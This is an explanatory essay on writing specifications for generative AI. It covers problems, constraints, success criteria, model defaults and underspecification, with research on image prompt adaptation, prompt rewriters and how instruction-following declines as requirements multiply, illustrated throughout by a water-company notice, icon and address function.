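# Specifying Problems, Constraints and Success Criteria When Directing Generative AI

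## What does a person specify, and what does the model fill in?

Generative AI models produce text, images, computer code and other material in response to a request, usually made in ordinary language. The result more or less fits what the person asked for. A prompt is everything the person gives the model for a task, including instructions, examples and attached documents. The specification states what the person wants, and it can be one sentence or forty pages long. It is a set of requirements, each of which is one thing the output must do or be.

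Hardly any specification covers everything the person wants. The model still has to produce a complete output, so it fills in the rest. If a person requests a notice without specifying its length, for example, the model determines the length.

Suppose an employee of a water company types, "Write a notice telling residents that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9:00 to 13:00." This prompt specifies the day and the hours but little else. It leaves open the notice's length and language, which Tuesday it means, whether it gives a reason, and whether it advises people to fill a few saucepans beforehand. The model will fill in all of these, and the employee may notice only some of them. If the draft gives "essential maintenance" as the reason, it contains a factual claim that nobody at the company supplied.

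### One prompt, many possible outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text before the next step. The same prompt can therefore give different results on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the results vary. According to the glossary to Anthropic's *AI Fluency*, a 2025 course on working with AI, high temperature gives more varied output and low temperature gives more predictable output. Many image generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step, so different noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. In both cases, a prompt can produce many possible outputs, some much more likely than others, and the person usually sees only one.

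Requirements narrow the spread. Let A₁ be the set of all outputs that meet the first requirement, A₂ the set that meets the second, and so on. The outputs that fit the whole specification are the ones in every set:

A = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Adding a requirement can shrink A or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. An enormous number of texts give the day and both times. Far fewer do so in 120 words or less, and fewer still do so in both English and Polish within that limit. A can also be empty, for instance if the company wants six languages in large type on one postcard.

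In real models, a requirement in the prompt makes outputs that meet it more likely but doesn't rule out the rest. A prompt also ranks the outputs that meet its requirements. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), a paper in formal logic, calls this the prompt's "pragmatic force" and separates it from the literal content, which works as constraints. The paper includes a proof that prompts are nonmonotonic, meaning that a statement that holds for the top-ranked outputs under one prompt can become false when another instruction is added. For example, if the employee added "this will go out as a text message", one would no longer expect a heading and a greeting, although nobody prohibited them.

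### Where defaults come from

A default is what a model does when the prompt doesn't specify something. Defaults come from training, which for most language models has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further on example answers and ratings of its own answers until it behaves as an assistant.

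The second stage narrows the spread a lot. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared the two versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, on eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", sampling 50 answers per prompt from each version. On all eight, the post-trained version named fewer different subjects and returned to its most common one more often. It had also settled on a subject before its first word. When the researchers started its answer with a different subject, its uncertainty about the following tokens went up.

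They measured that uncertainty in nats, a unit of entropy in which an even choice among k options scores ln k. On ordinary web text, the post-trained model's median was 1.74 nats per token, about the same as an even choice among six tokens. On its own chat answers, the median was 0.02, so the model was typically almost certain of the next token. The model is well behind today's best and the prompts were simple, so the exact figures may not carry over. The lower uncertainty on chat answers agrees with earlier research on the loss of variety after post-training.

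So if someone tests a prompt by running it ten times and gets nearly identical drafts of the notice, the specification may be complete, or the model may only be filling in the missing details the same way each time.

Defaults also differ from model to model. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave several model families minimal inputs with no topic. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of downloadable models, produced programming content 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Llama's most frequent category was literary text, at 9.1%, while Qwen often produced multiple-choice questions. A real request for a notice would include a topic, but these inputs show what training contributes when the prompt contributes almost nothing. The results give some reason to expect that a prompt that relies on one model's defaults will produce different output on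 another.

Developers choose some defaults deliberately. The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines defaults as the assistant's "best guess" behaviour when the user or developer has not specified a preference. Neither can override the hard rules. A hint is enough to change tone and style, but changing truthfulness or objectivity takes an explicit instruction. OpenAI writes this guidance down partly because a model has only the current interaction to work from, which rarely includes the user's full situation or how the output will be used. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, so the document is better evidence of what the company intends than of what a given model does.

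OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds a subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states that the aim is good judgement in situations that instructions don't explicitly address. If this works, the default notice will depend less on a general rule about style and more on what the model can gather about the water company. Two employees with different chat histories could then send the same request and get different notices.

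Leaving something to a default is often harmless, but it becomes underspecification when the missing requirement matters. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. A prompt that doesn't mention the typeface, for example, is not underspecified if any typeface will do.

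A prompt's length is a poor guide to how much it leaves open. Yang and colleagues give the example of a detailed prompt for a travel adviser that covers tone, subject matter, clarifying questions and a ban on handling bookings. It never mentions visas or weather warnings, so a seven-day China itinerary for July fits the prompt with or without them. The much shorter prompt "Convert 13:00 to the 12-hour clock" leaves nothing important open. Yang and colleagues found that models often meet omitted requirements anyway, especially those about format, probably because post-training has built in the common ones. Rules for special cases, like the weather warning, are harder to infer.

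Underspecification is also different from ambiguity, where the prompt covers the matter but can be read in two ways. For example, "Tuesday" is ambiguous on a card that might arrive on a Wednesday, because the reader may not know which Tuesday is meant.

### The parts of a specification

With more time, the employee might have sent this instead (the labels in brackets mark what each part does):

> Homes on the closed main will have no running water on Tuesday 9 March from 9:00 to 13:00, and people who don't know in advance can't store any (problem). The notice goes through the letterbox of every affected home. Some readers are elderly and some are still learning English (audience). Use at most 120 words, give no reason for the work, and print no phone number except the helpline on the attached sheet (constraints). The notice is good enough if someone reading only it can say the day and date,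 when the water goes off and comes back, and what to do before 9:00 (criteria). A friendly tone would be nice if there is room (preference).

The company also wants a warning icon. The one-line request is "Draw an icon for no water." A likely result is a tap with a red bar through it, which is uncomfortably close to the standard sign for water that is unsafe to drink. A fuller brief deals with that:

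> People looking at the notice or at our online map need to understand that the water is off before they read anything (problem). They include children and people who read no English (audience). The symbol must be square, in one colour on white, with no letters or numbers, and must not resemble the "not drinking water" sign (constraints). It works if the shape is still clear at 5 millimetres wide, and if nine out of ten residents who see it without a caption say it means the water is off (criteria).

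If a person asks for "a function that picks the addresses to notify", the model may select them by street name or postcode. A street can have two mains under it, so the function could include addresses that the affected main doesn't serve.

> Every home supplied through the closed pipes must receive the notice, and no other home should (problem). Our mailing program will call the function, and two colleagues who know basic Python will maintain it (audience). Use only Python and its standard library, and do not change the address table (constraints). Given the attached test map of 40 addresses, the function must return exactly the 23 on the attached list, each once, and if no pipes are closed, it must return an empty list (criteria).

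In all three briefs, some constraints follow from the audience. The icon has no letters because some viewers can't read them, and the function avoids extra libraries partly for the sake of the two colleagues.

A problem is a situation that somebody wants changed. People often state a solution they have already picked, such as "write a notice", instead of the problem. Here the problem is that households may be caught without water, and a text message or a knock on the door might work better than a paper notice. A model given only the request for a notice has little basis for suggesting either.

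Constraints are easy to confuse with preferences because people phrase them the same way. A constraint rules out some outputs that would otherwise solve the problem. For example, the word limit excludes a 140-word notice even if it would inform residents well. A preference only ranks the remaining outputs. "Keep it short and friendly" doesn't show which of the two qualities is optional. One way to tell a constraint from a preference is to ask whether the employee would send back an otherwise good notice for failing on that point.

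A success criterion states what must be true of the output for it to be good enough. It can overlap with a constraint. For example, limiting a notice to "at most 120 words" excludes longer notices and gives a checker something to count. An instruction about method is not a success criterion, because a model can follow "write three drafts and pick the clearest" exactly and still return a notice with no date.

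The *AI Fluency* course makes much the same distinction between "product description" (the output, its format, audience and style) and "process description" (how the AI should go about the work). Anthropic adds there that guiding the process can matter as much as specifying the end goal. That seems right where the person has relevant knowledge that the model lacks, or where the method matters for its own sake, as in an instruction to take the hours only from the signed-off schedule. But instructions about method can go out of date. The Model Spec used to advise models to show their working before answering hard calculation problems, and OpenAI reports that newer models learn to do this on their own through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The criterion behind the advice, that the answer be correct, remains just as useful.

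### Older versions of the same difficulty

Research on incomplete specifications predates generative AI. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six marks of a well structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The others require that the solver can represent the possible states, moves and relevant knowledge, that this representation accurately reflects the real world, and that all of this takes a practical amount of computation. Few problems meet these requirements, and even in chess, where a "best move" exists in principle, a player can only estimate it. Simon concluded that problems become well structured "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers".

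Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client mentions a budget and the size of the family or the number of rooms. Further conversation adds some detail, but the goals are still far from complete. The architect supplies the rest from memory as the work goes on. Designing a house brings to mind the site, the number of storeys and the type of frame, and the heating system then brings to mind the indoor temperature it has to maintain. The order matters too, since starting with the façade leads to a different house from starting with the rooms.

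Simon makes an exception for an architect who takes a standard design off the shelf, because that task is not ill structured. A model given a one-line request for a notice can resemble either that architect or one who develops a new design, because it draws on a vast store of knowledge about notices but may still produce something close to the standard one. The architect's client at least sees drawings before construction begins.

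In the same year, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that a planner can't first define a "wicked" public policy problem and then solve it, because the information needed to define it depends on the solutions the planner has in mind. Someone who describes poverty as a lack of skills is already likely to have a training programme in mind. Simon saw no real boundary between well and ill structured problems and expected existing AI methods to handle both, whereas Rittel and Webber thought social planning differed in kind from the problems of science and engineering. The water notice is a tame problem by their standards, but a draft can still change the brief. On reading "fill a jug before 9:00", the employee may remember the residents on home dialysis, for whom a jug is useless and a notice is the wrong solution.

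Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering concerned with working out what a system should do. Its textbook rule, as given in lecture slides by Osterweil (2014), is to state what the functions are and not how to compute them. The rule is harder to follow than it looks, because people use the word "requirement" for many different things. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) lists seven examples, among them a maximum weight for the computer, a completion date, the use of the programming language Ada, and lift doors that begin to open within half a second of a passenger pressing the button. Only the last two or three of the seven are requirements in Jackson's narrow sense, conditions that the customer wants to hold in the environment, meaning the world outside the machine. Pamela Zave, who developed the framework with him, writes that the environment "is the only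 thing" for requirements.

Jackson divides the matter into three statements. R is the requirement. E describes how the world behaves anyway. S is the specification, a word he reserves for what the machine must do at the points where it touches the world. The work is finished when R follows from the other two:

E, S ⊢ R

For a lift, R is that the rising car stops at the floor. E includes two facts: a sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. S requires the machine to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on. If E and S both hold, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If E is wrong, for instance because the brakes have worn, the software can satisfy S and still stop the car far enough from the floor to trip a passenger.

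For the water company, R is that no affected household gets caught without water. S covers the notice and the function. E includes the assumptions that residents open their post by Monday evening and that the address table lists every flat. If the table leaves out the flats above the shops, the function can return all 23 test addresses correctly and those tenants will still lose their water without warning on Tuesday morning. None of the three briefs above covers how complete the table is, and a model given only the table may be unable to detect the gap. An employee who adds "the table may be missing flats converted since 2020" puts part of E into the prompt, and the model can then flag the gap or propose another source of addresses.

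## How much of an image's quality comes from the prompt, and how much from the model?

If the water company gets a better icon this year than last year, the cause could be a better brief or a better image model. It is hard to tell which, because people change how they write prompts when they move to a new model. One way to find out is to run the old prompts on the new model.

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) did this with two of OpenAI's image generators, DALL-E 2 and its successor DALL-E 3. Both models are now outdated, and a 2026 comparison of image editors, *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing*, covers models such as GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, Nano Banana 2 and Qwen-Image-3.0. The DALL-E percentages describe only one upgrade, but the method would work on any.

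### Running old prompts on a new model

The researchers ran two experiments and preregistered both, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. After exclusions, they had 3,750 participants and nearly 37,000 prompts. In December 2023, 1,893 people each tried to copy one of 15 target images, including architectural photographs and graphic designs. In the summer of 2025, another 1,857 people each designed a logo from one of 15 short briefs. One brief came from a family-owned brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley on its beer labels.

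The two tasks were otherwise the same. Each person was randomly assigned DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which the language model GPT-4 silently rewrote every prompt, and nobody knew which system they had. They had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth. Nothing carried over from one prompt to the next, so each prompt had to contain the whole brief.

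The researchers scored the copies with CLIP, a neural network that converts an image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and it reaches 1 when they point the same way. Because the same prompt gives a different image each time, they generated ten images per prompt and averaged the scores.

Logos have no target to compare with. Here a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, looked at nearly 21 million pairs of logos and picked the one that better met the brief. The researchers then gave each logo a strength β, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into a scale:

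Pr(logo i beats logo j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

People with DALL-E 3 did better at both tasks. Their copies scored 0.0164 higher on average, or about 0.19 standard deviations. Their logos were 0.81 stronger, or 0.57 standard deviations. By the formula, a logo that is 0.81 stronger wins about 69% of the time.

In both tasks they also wrote prompts about a quarter longer than the DALL-E 2 group's, and they were more likely to refine the previous prompt than to start again. The share of nouns and adjectives was nearly the same in both groups, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding.

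The replay splits the total gain in two:

total gain = [new model, old prompts − old model, old prompts] + [new model, new prompts − new model, old prompts]

The first bracket is the model effect, the gain that a person gets by changing nothing except the model. The second is the prompting effect, the further gain from prompts that people wrote while using the new model. The published version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* gives these results:

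| | Copying a target image (CLIP similarity) | Designing a logo (Bradley–Terry strength) |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain from DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 | 0.8075 |
| Model effect | 0.0084 (51%) | 0.748 (92.7%) |
| Prompting effect | 0.0079 (48%) | 0.0577 (7.2%) |

Changed prompts accounted for about half of the improvement in copying. For logos, they accounted for about 7% of the improvement, and that small effect could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The prompt and model shares don't add up to exactly 100% because the researchers estimated each effect separately.

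Roughly half of the gain in copying came from the new prompts, but that half also required the new model. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 3 prompts on DALL-E 2, they found no detectable benefit in either task. The longer prompts helped only on a model that could use the extra detail.

The exact shares are uncertain. The replay of the copying task was an exploratory analysis, done months after the experiment. GPT-4 also rewrote prompts in the "unrewritten" DALL-E 3 group. OpenAI offered no way to turn this off, so the researchers put a hidden instruction before each prompt telling GPT-4 to use it as written. GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts, though less heavily. If it padded the short DALL-E 2 prompts more than the longer DALL-E 3 ones, some of the 48% reflects damage GPT-4 did to the DALL-E 2 prompts.

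The logo scores have a different weakness. People also judged about 19,000 pairs, but they disagreed so much that for several briefs their agreement was close to chance. A small language model's scores are at least consistent, but if they mostly reflect polish, they will reflect improvements from a better image model and may miss those from a more careful prompt.

### Why a fixed target makes the difference

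Someone using a model to copy a photograph will accept very few images. The model's defaults are nearly always wrong, because the photograph has one particular sky and one particular camera angle. Each further detail is worth adding to the prompt if the model can follow it. DALL-E 3 could follow more details than DALL-E 2, so it was worth including more of them.

The brewery would be happy with any of thousands of pine trees, so the model's default tree is fine. A newer model draws a better one from the same prompt.

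If any clear symbol will do for the water company's icon, the company can reuse last year's brief with this year's model and expect most of the benefit of the upgrade. If the icon has to match the line thickness and rounded corners of a set already on the company's map, the company should revisit the brief and find out how much more detail the new model can use.

This explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't isolate it. The researchers assigned models at random within each task, but they ran the tasks 18 months apart with different participants and scoring. In the copying experiment, 31% of participants said they had never used GPT, compared with about 10% in the logo experiment. Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, suggests in its summary that a company sorting customer complaints could gain a lot from learning to prompt each new model. That's plausible,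 since sorting complaints, like copying an image, has a right answer. But the experiments included no text tasks, which Jahani and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Is it worth more effort to prompt a better model?

Jahani and colleagues begin with a small mathematical model of the person writing the prompt. Quality Q depends on the image model's capacity θ, the person's skill s and the effort x that goes into prompting:

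Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

Quality rises with effort but can never pass 1, a perfect copy. Effort costs k per unit, so the person chooses x to maximise Q − kx. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best effort x* and the quality Q* that it achieves:

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)  and  Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

In the December 2025 preprint the researchers wrote that, as capacity increases, the best effort "also rises". This is true only part of the time. Write a for θs and differentiate:

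dx*/da = (1 − ln(a/k)) / a²

This is positive only while ln(a/k) is below 1, that is, while θs is below e·k (e is about 2.718). Beyond that point, a better model makes it rational to put in less effort. At the turning point, Q* is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so an upgrade makes more effort worthwhile only for people whose best achievable result is still less than 63% of perfect. The researchers also assume that k is close to zero because another prompt is so easy to try, and this puts almost everyone past the turning point.

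For example, if k = 0.01 and s = 1, raising capacity from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the best effort from 7.8 to 5.5. The model effect is +0.018, but the prompting effect is −0.011 because the person uses some of the improvement to save effort. The preprint's appendix has a formula for the prompting effect that turns negative at the same point.

The published version corrects the sentence to say that the best level of effort "may change". The measured split doesn't depend on any of this, since the replay uses no formula. But if effort is only a small burden, the equation predicts that people who got DALL-E 3 would put in less of it, and they wrote longer prompts. Perhaps they found effort more burdensome than the researchers assumed. It may also be a mistake to represent a model's ability with one number, since part of what changed was that DALL-E 3 could use kinds of detail that DALL-E 2 could not.

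For open-ended tasks, the researchers use a formula with no ceiling, Q = ln(1 + (θ + s)x). The best effort is then 1/k − 1/(θ + s), which always rises with capacity. For a small upgrade, the prompting effect's share of the gain is k/(θ + s), which is small when k, the burden of each unit of effort, is low. This agrees only loosely with the logo result, because nobody measured k.

### When prompts change the image without improving it

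Figures from everyday use seem to contradict the logo result. *Learning to Prompt* (Lin, 2025) studied Midjourney, an image generator whose users, many of them hobbyists and professional designers, long worked in a public chat channel where anyone could see their prompts and images. When version 4 replaced version 3 in late 2022, users added words like "realistic" and "detailed" less often because the new version's images were more realistic and detailed by default. They used more colour words and camera terms, which the new version handled better, and their prompts grew by about three words from an average of 20.

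Lin then also ran a replay, taking the final prompts from 1,000 working sessions on each version and running all of them on both versions. Each old prompt was paired with the most similar available new one. GPT-4o described every image, and another model turned the descriptions into lists of numbers. Lin used these to measure how far each change alone moved the result from the old prompt's image on the old version toward the new prompt's image on the new version. Changing only the prompt covered 73% of the distance, changing only the model covered 20%, and the remaining 7% was a joint effect.

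These percentages measure how much the images changed, not whether they improved. Asking for a blue tap instead of a red one can change the picture a lot without making it better. The two prompts in a pair also come from separate sessions, and often from different people, so one may ask for a robot on a beach and the other for a robot in a kitchen. All of that difference is attributed to the prompt, even if nobody adapted their prompts. The 73% is therefore probably too high as an estimate of adaptation, and it can't be compared with the 7% from the logo experiment. A useful check would be to repeat the calculation for pairs of prompts written for the same version.

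Lin also estimated how much people gain from seeing each image before writing the next prompt. In a simulation based on landscape sessions, users who had to choose all their prompts in advance needed about four times as many (313% more).

### Can people get the image that the model can make?

A disappointing image can mean that the model is unable to produce the right one. Or the model could produce it, and the user didn't find the words. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two. Let r(x) be how well an image x serves a particular user. Then the user's total shortfall is:

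[r(best possible image) − r(best image the model can make)] + [r(best image the model can make) − r(image the user got)]

They call the first bracket the producibility gap and the second the steerability gap. To measure steerability, they generated the target image with the same model that people would then use to copy it. Because the model has already made that image, the producibility gap is zero and any shortfall is part of the steerability gap.

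Researchers tested ten image models, including DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, by having 277 people try to copy 554 target images, with five attempts at each. Other people judged 60% of the copies unsatisfactory and were "very satisfied" with 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Even this improvement was partly luck. The researchers had a language model write variations of each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the images. With the same number of attempts as people had, the model's best variation achieved 52% of the improvement that people achieved with their best attempt. With 20 attempts, it reached 87%.

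This seems to conflict with Lin's estimate that feedback saves three prompts out of four. The difference may arise partly because Lin's simulated users had to reach the real user's exact final prompt, even if another would have worked as well, whereas the blind rewriter only needed to produce a similar image. For someone in the water company's position, Vafa and colleagues' result suggests generating a batch of icons from slightly different prompts and choosing one before spending long on the wording.

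Poor descriptions were only part of the problem. For 54% of first attempts, judges thought the prompt described the target better than it described the resulting image. In those cases, the person had described the target reasonably well, but the model had drawn something else.

Vafa and colleagues then let people refine an image without rewriting the prompt. After the first prompt, the system showed two variations of the current image, and the user picked one or kept the current image. When the suggestions were tuned by reinforcement learning, images improved more than twice as much over five rounds as they did with prompt rewriting, both for ordinary pictures (0.053 against 0.025 on a similarity scale) and for abstract tile patterns (0.072 against 0.029). The method requires access to the model's internals, so they had to use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small and already old model.

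### What words leave out

Words convey what kind of thing is in a picture more easily than exactly how it looks. "A tap with a diagonal bar" describes countless taps, and most people couldn't describe the curve of the one they have in mind. *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (2026) accepts this limit by counting a caption as good if someone could use it to rebuild an image with the same meaning, even if the pixels differ. Very long descriptions do convey some of the appearance. In *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro described photographs as exhaustively as it could, and the image generator Imagen 4.0 redrew them from the descriptions. The new images resembled their originals more than they resembled unrelated pictures, though this is a weak test of similarity.

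Adding more prose to a prompt doesn't necessarily improve the image. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of increasing length for the same images, with the longer ones elaborating on the same objects and relations. Each of the five downloadable image models they tested did worse with its longest description than with its shortest. When they had a model reconstruct one picture, the longer prose brought the result no closer to the original.

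Reconstruction improved steadily when they instead used a form with named fields for each object's position (as a box with coordinates), its depth in the scene and its relation to other objects. They also trained a separate image model for each level of detail in the form. The score on a test of following complex requests rose from 46.8 with the barest form to 57.7 with the fullest. The fuller forms were three times as long, but the added length brought new information.

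For the icon, "a striking, beautifully balanced composition" adds hardly any information, while "the bar runs from bottom left to top right and crosses the spout" adds a requirement. A form full of coordinates is less likely to help a model that never trained on them.

A model may also ignore a position that the prompt states clearly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Everything in Its Place*, tested 23 models on 1,230 prompts of about 60 words, each with ten requirements about objects and their arrangement. The models were good at drawing the right objects with the right colours and materials, but worse at relative position, comparisons such as "three times taller", and showing one thing partly hidden behind another. The newest of those models, such as the original Nano Banana, already have successors, so this weakness may have shrunk.

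Some qualities are hard to put into words. In *OnomaCompass* (2026), a study of designing surface textures, people using Nano Banana praised the control it gave them when they could clearly describe what they wanted, but their main complaint was that describing it was difficult.

A reference image avoids much of this problem. If the company attaches three of its existing icons, it conveys their line thickness and corner style without anyone having to describe them. The written prompt then only needs to specify what should change and what must stay the same.

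A reference image still needs a constraint to go with it. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026) describes tests of 12 prompts for repairing damaged pictures. This is a fixed-target task on a much newer model, and the input picture already supplies most of the content. Without an instruction to be faithful, Nano Banana 2 tended to add attractive texture that wasn't in the original. Short prompts that told the model to preserve detail and structure gave the most faithful results overall, although longer prompts helped with hard cases such as lettering.

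### When software rewrites the prompt

A language model could write image prompts for people who struggle to do so. The third group in each DALL-E experiment tested this, with GPT-4 expanding prompts out of participants' view. In the copying task, rewriting removed 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3 (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). In the logo task, it raised the gain by 3.2% (95% confidence interval −5.6% to 12.1%). Jahani and colleagues write in their abstract that well-aligned rewriting "can modestly improve performance", but the logo result doesn't show an improvement because its interval includes zero.

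The explanation is the same as for the prompts themselves. The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added details. An extra sprig of barley does no harm in a logo, but when the user is trying to copy a target image, every invented detail is a requirement that the user never set and the target doesn't meet.

Rewriting has since become a standard part of image generators, and the rewriters are far better. *Qwen-Image-PE* (2026) reports results for one current model, Qwen-Image-2.1, on a benchmark that covers lighting, composition and layout. The model scored 54.4 with users' original requests, 60.1 when GPT-5.5 rewrote them, and 62.2 with a rewriter trained for the purpose, so a general language model achieved most of the gain. In another test, Chen and colleagues kept the image model fixed and varied the language model that expanded the requests. The share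 of requests drawn correctly rose from 46.4% with the smallest language model to 86.8% with the largest, though part of that gap is due to the smallest one getting stuck in loops before it finished a usable prompt.

These tests keep the image model fixed and vary the prompt, so they don't give a new figure for the split between prompt and model. They do make that split harder to define, because in a product with a built-in rewriter, another model writes much of the prompt that reaches the image model, and an upgrade may replace both models at once.

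The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes stripping detailed image descriptions down to something like a user's short request, then training a rewriter to reverse the process by filling in lighting, materials and arrangement. The rewriter therefore learns to add what pictures of that kind usually contain, which is a good guide to what the brewery might like but a poor guide to the particular picture somebody has in mind. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) warns that rewriters can read too much into a short request. Its remedy is to generate a first image from the user's own words and show it to the rewriter along with the prompt.

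*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) says that its prompt rewriter should translate the user's intent and never do worse than leaving the prompt alone. That rule is sensible, but to follow it the rewriter has to recognise when to leave a prompt alone. "A tap with a diagonal bar" reads the same whether the user would accept any such icon or wants to match an existing one. A user who has a particular picture in mind can say so and attach it.

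## What happens when requirements are left out, or too many are put in?

A language model often fills in what the user left out, as the prompt rewriters in image tools do. Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt doesn't state, and how well they perform when it states nearly every requirement at once.

### Testing requirements that nobody stated

The researchers chose three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code to learners. Some requirements came from prompts that people had published online. GPT-4o generated others, partly by listing ways each task could go wrong and partly by identifying gaps in smaller models' outputs. Three people per task then picked the requirements they thought important, and the researchers kept 20 per task that at least one person had picked. The 60 requirements include "must not use Markdown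 syntax" for product descriptions and, for travel advice, a reminder about visas.

Each prompt had a one-line description of the task and 10 of its 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the list, so that one prompt had requirements 1 to 10, the next had 2 to 11, and so on. Each requirement therefore appeared in half of the prompts, which let the researchers compare results with and without it.

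They ran the prompts on GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, all of which are now old. For each requirement they built a validator, either a short program or a set of checking steps for another language model to follow. A person reviewed 1,095 of the language model's verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them.

When a prompt left out a requirement, the outputs met it 22.6% less often on average, and 93.1% less often in the worst case. But for 41.1% of the combinations of requirement, prompt and model, at least 98% of the outputs still met the requirement.

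That share varied a lot with the kind of requirement. It was 70.7% for format, such as opening with a summary, 39.9% for content, 32.0% for style, and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations. Even the last figure may be too high, because the validators counted a conditional requirement as met whenever the situation didn't arise.

Models also met 65.2% of the requirements from published prompts without being told to. Only 14.3% of the requirements in those prompts were conditional, compared with 40% of the full list. So people seem to write down much of what a model would do anyway and leave out many of the special cases that it would miss. Some of the overlap may exist because developers trained models to do what prompts commonly asked for.

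The share fell from 41.1% to 25.1% when Yang and colleagues repeated the tests on health advice and lesson plans. Stating a requirement made about as much difference as before, with models meeting 83.6% of stated requirements and 59.5% of unstated ones. The 98% bar is strict, so a model can meet an unstated requirement more often than not and still fall well short of it.

### Defaults can change without warning

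An incomplete prompt can produce the right result, but that result may depend on other parts of the prompt. Yang and colleagues measured how much the success rate for each requirement varied from prompt to prompt, excluding requirements that conflicted with each other. The standard deviation was 0.8% for stated requirements and more than 7% for unstated ones.

A new model can also have different defaults. The researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most requirements held steady or improved from one version to the next. But 5.9% of unstated requirements got worse by more than 20%, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. Between May and August 2024, for example, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to make product descriptions skimmable when the prompt didn't ask for it.

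This hardly matters when a person reads each output before using it, but it matters more if the water company has a program that sends the same prompt for every closure. If last year's model always included advice to store some water and this year's often leaves it out, the program won't report an error.

### Professional tasks with shorter prompts

Most of these requirements are general enough that a model could guess them from the many similar texts it has seen. At work, the missing information is often a fact about the particular job. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and other experts compared the models' results with a professional's without being told which was which.

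In one experiment, researchers cut prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. The shorter prompts left out where to find specific data in the attached files, how to approach the problem, and formatting details. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

The experiment removed all three kinds of information together, so it can't show which one mattered most. It also used an earlier version of the task set, and GPT-5 is now an old model whose successors may be better at searching the attached files. Still, the result is a useful warning against cutting information from prompts just to make them shorter. A model has a reasonable chance of guessing that a report needs headings, but it is much less likely to guess which of two spreadsheets has the corrected figures.

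### When the prompt states nearly everything

Putting more requirements in a prompt can lower the share that a model meets. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B with prompts that stated 1, 5, 10 or 19 requirements. The models met a requirement stated alone 98.7% of the time on average. When the prompt stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama met 79.7%.

Compliance fell by over 5% for 37.5% of the requirements, and much more sharply for a few. GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples when explaining code, although no other requirement on the list obviously ruled them out.

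Adding requirements to a prompt affects some kinds of requirement much more than others. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 36 kinds of constraint, with between 1 and 12 in each prompt. When an exact number of paragraphs was the only constraint, the models always got it right, but averaged over all the prompts, they did so only 40% of the time. They avoided a given word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 90% of the time on average. Vasileva's explanation is that a model has to keep track of a count through the whole text, whereas avoiding a word is a simple choice each time it comes up. For the water notice, a model would therefore be more likely to miss the 120-word limit than to break the ban on giving a reason.

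### Multiplying the odds

An average of 85% can sound acceptable, but most people want an output that meets all of their requirements. If a model meets requirement i with probability pᵢ, and success on one has no bearing on success on another, the chance of meeting all n is the product:

P(all) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

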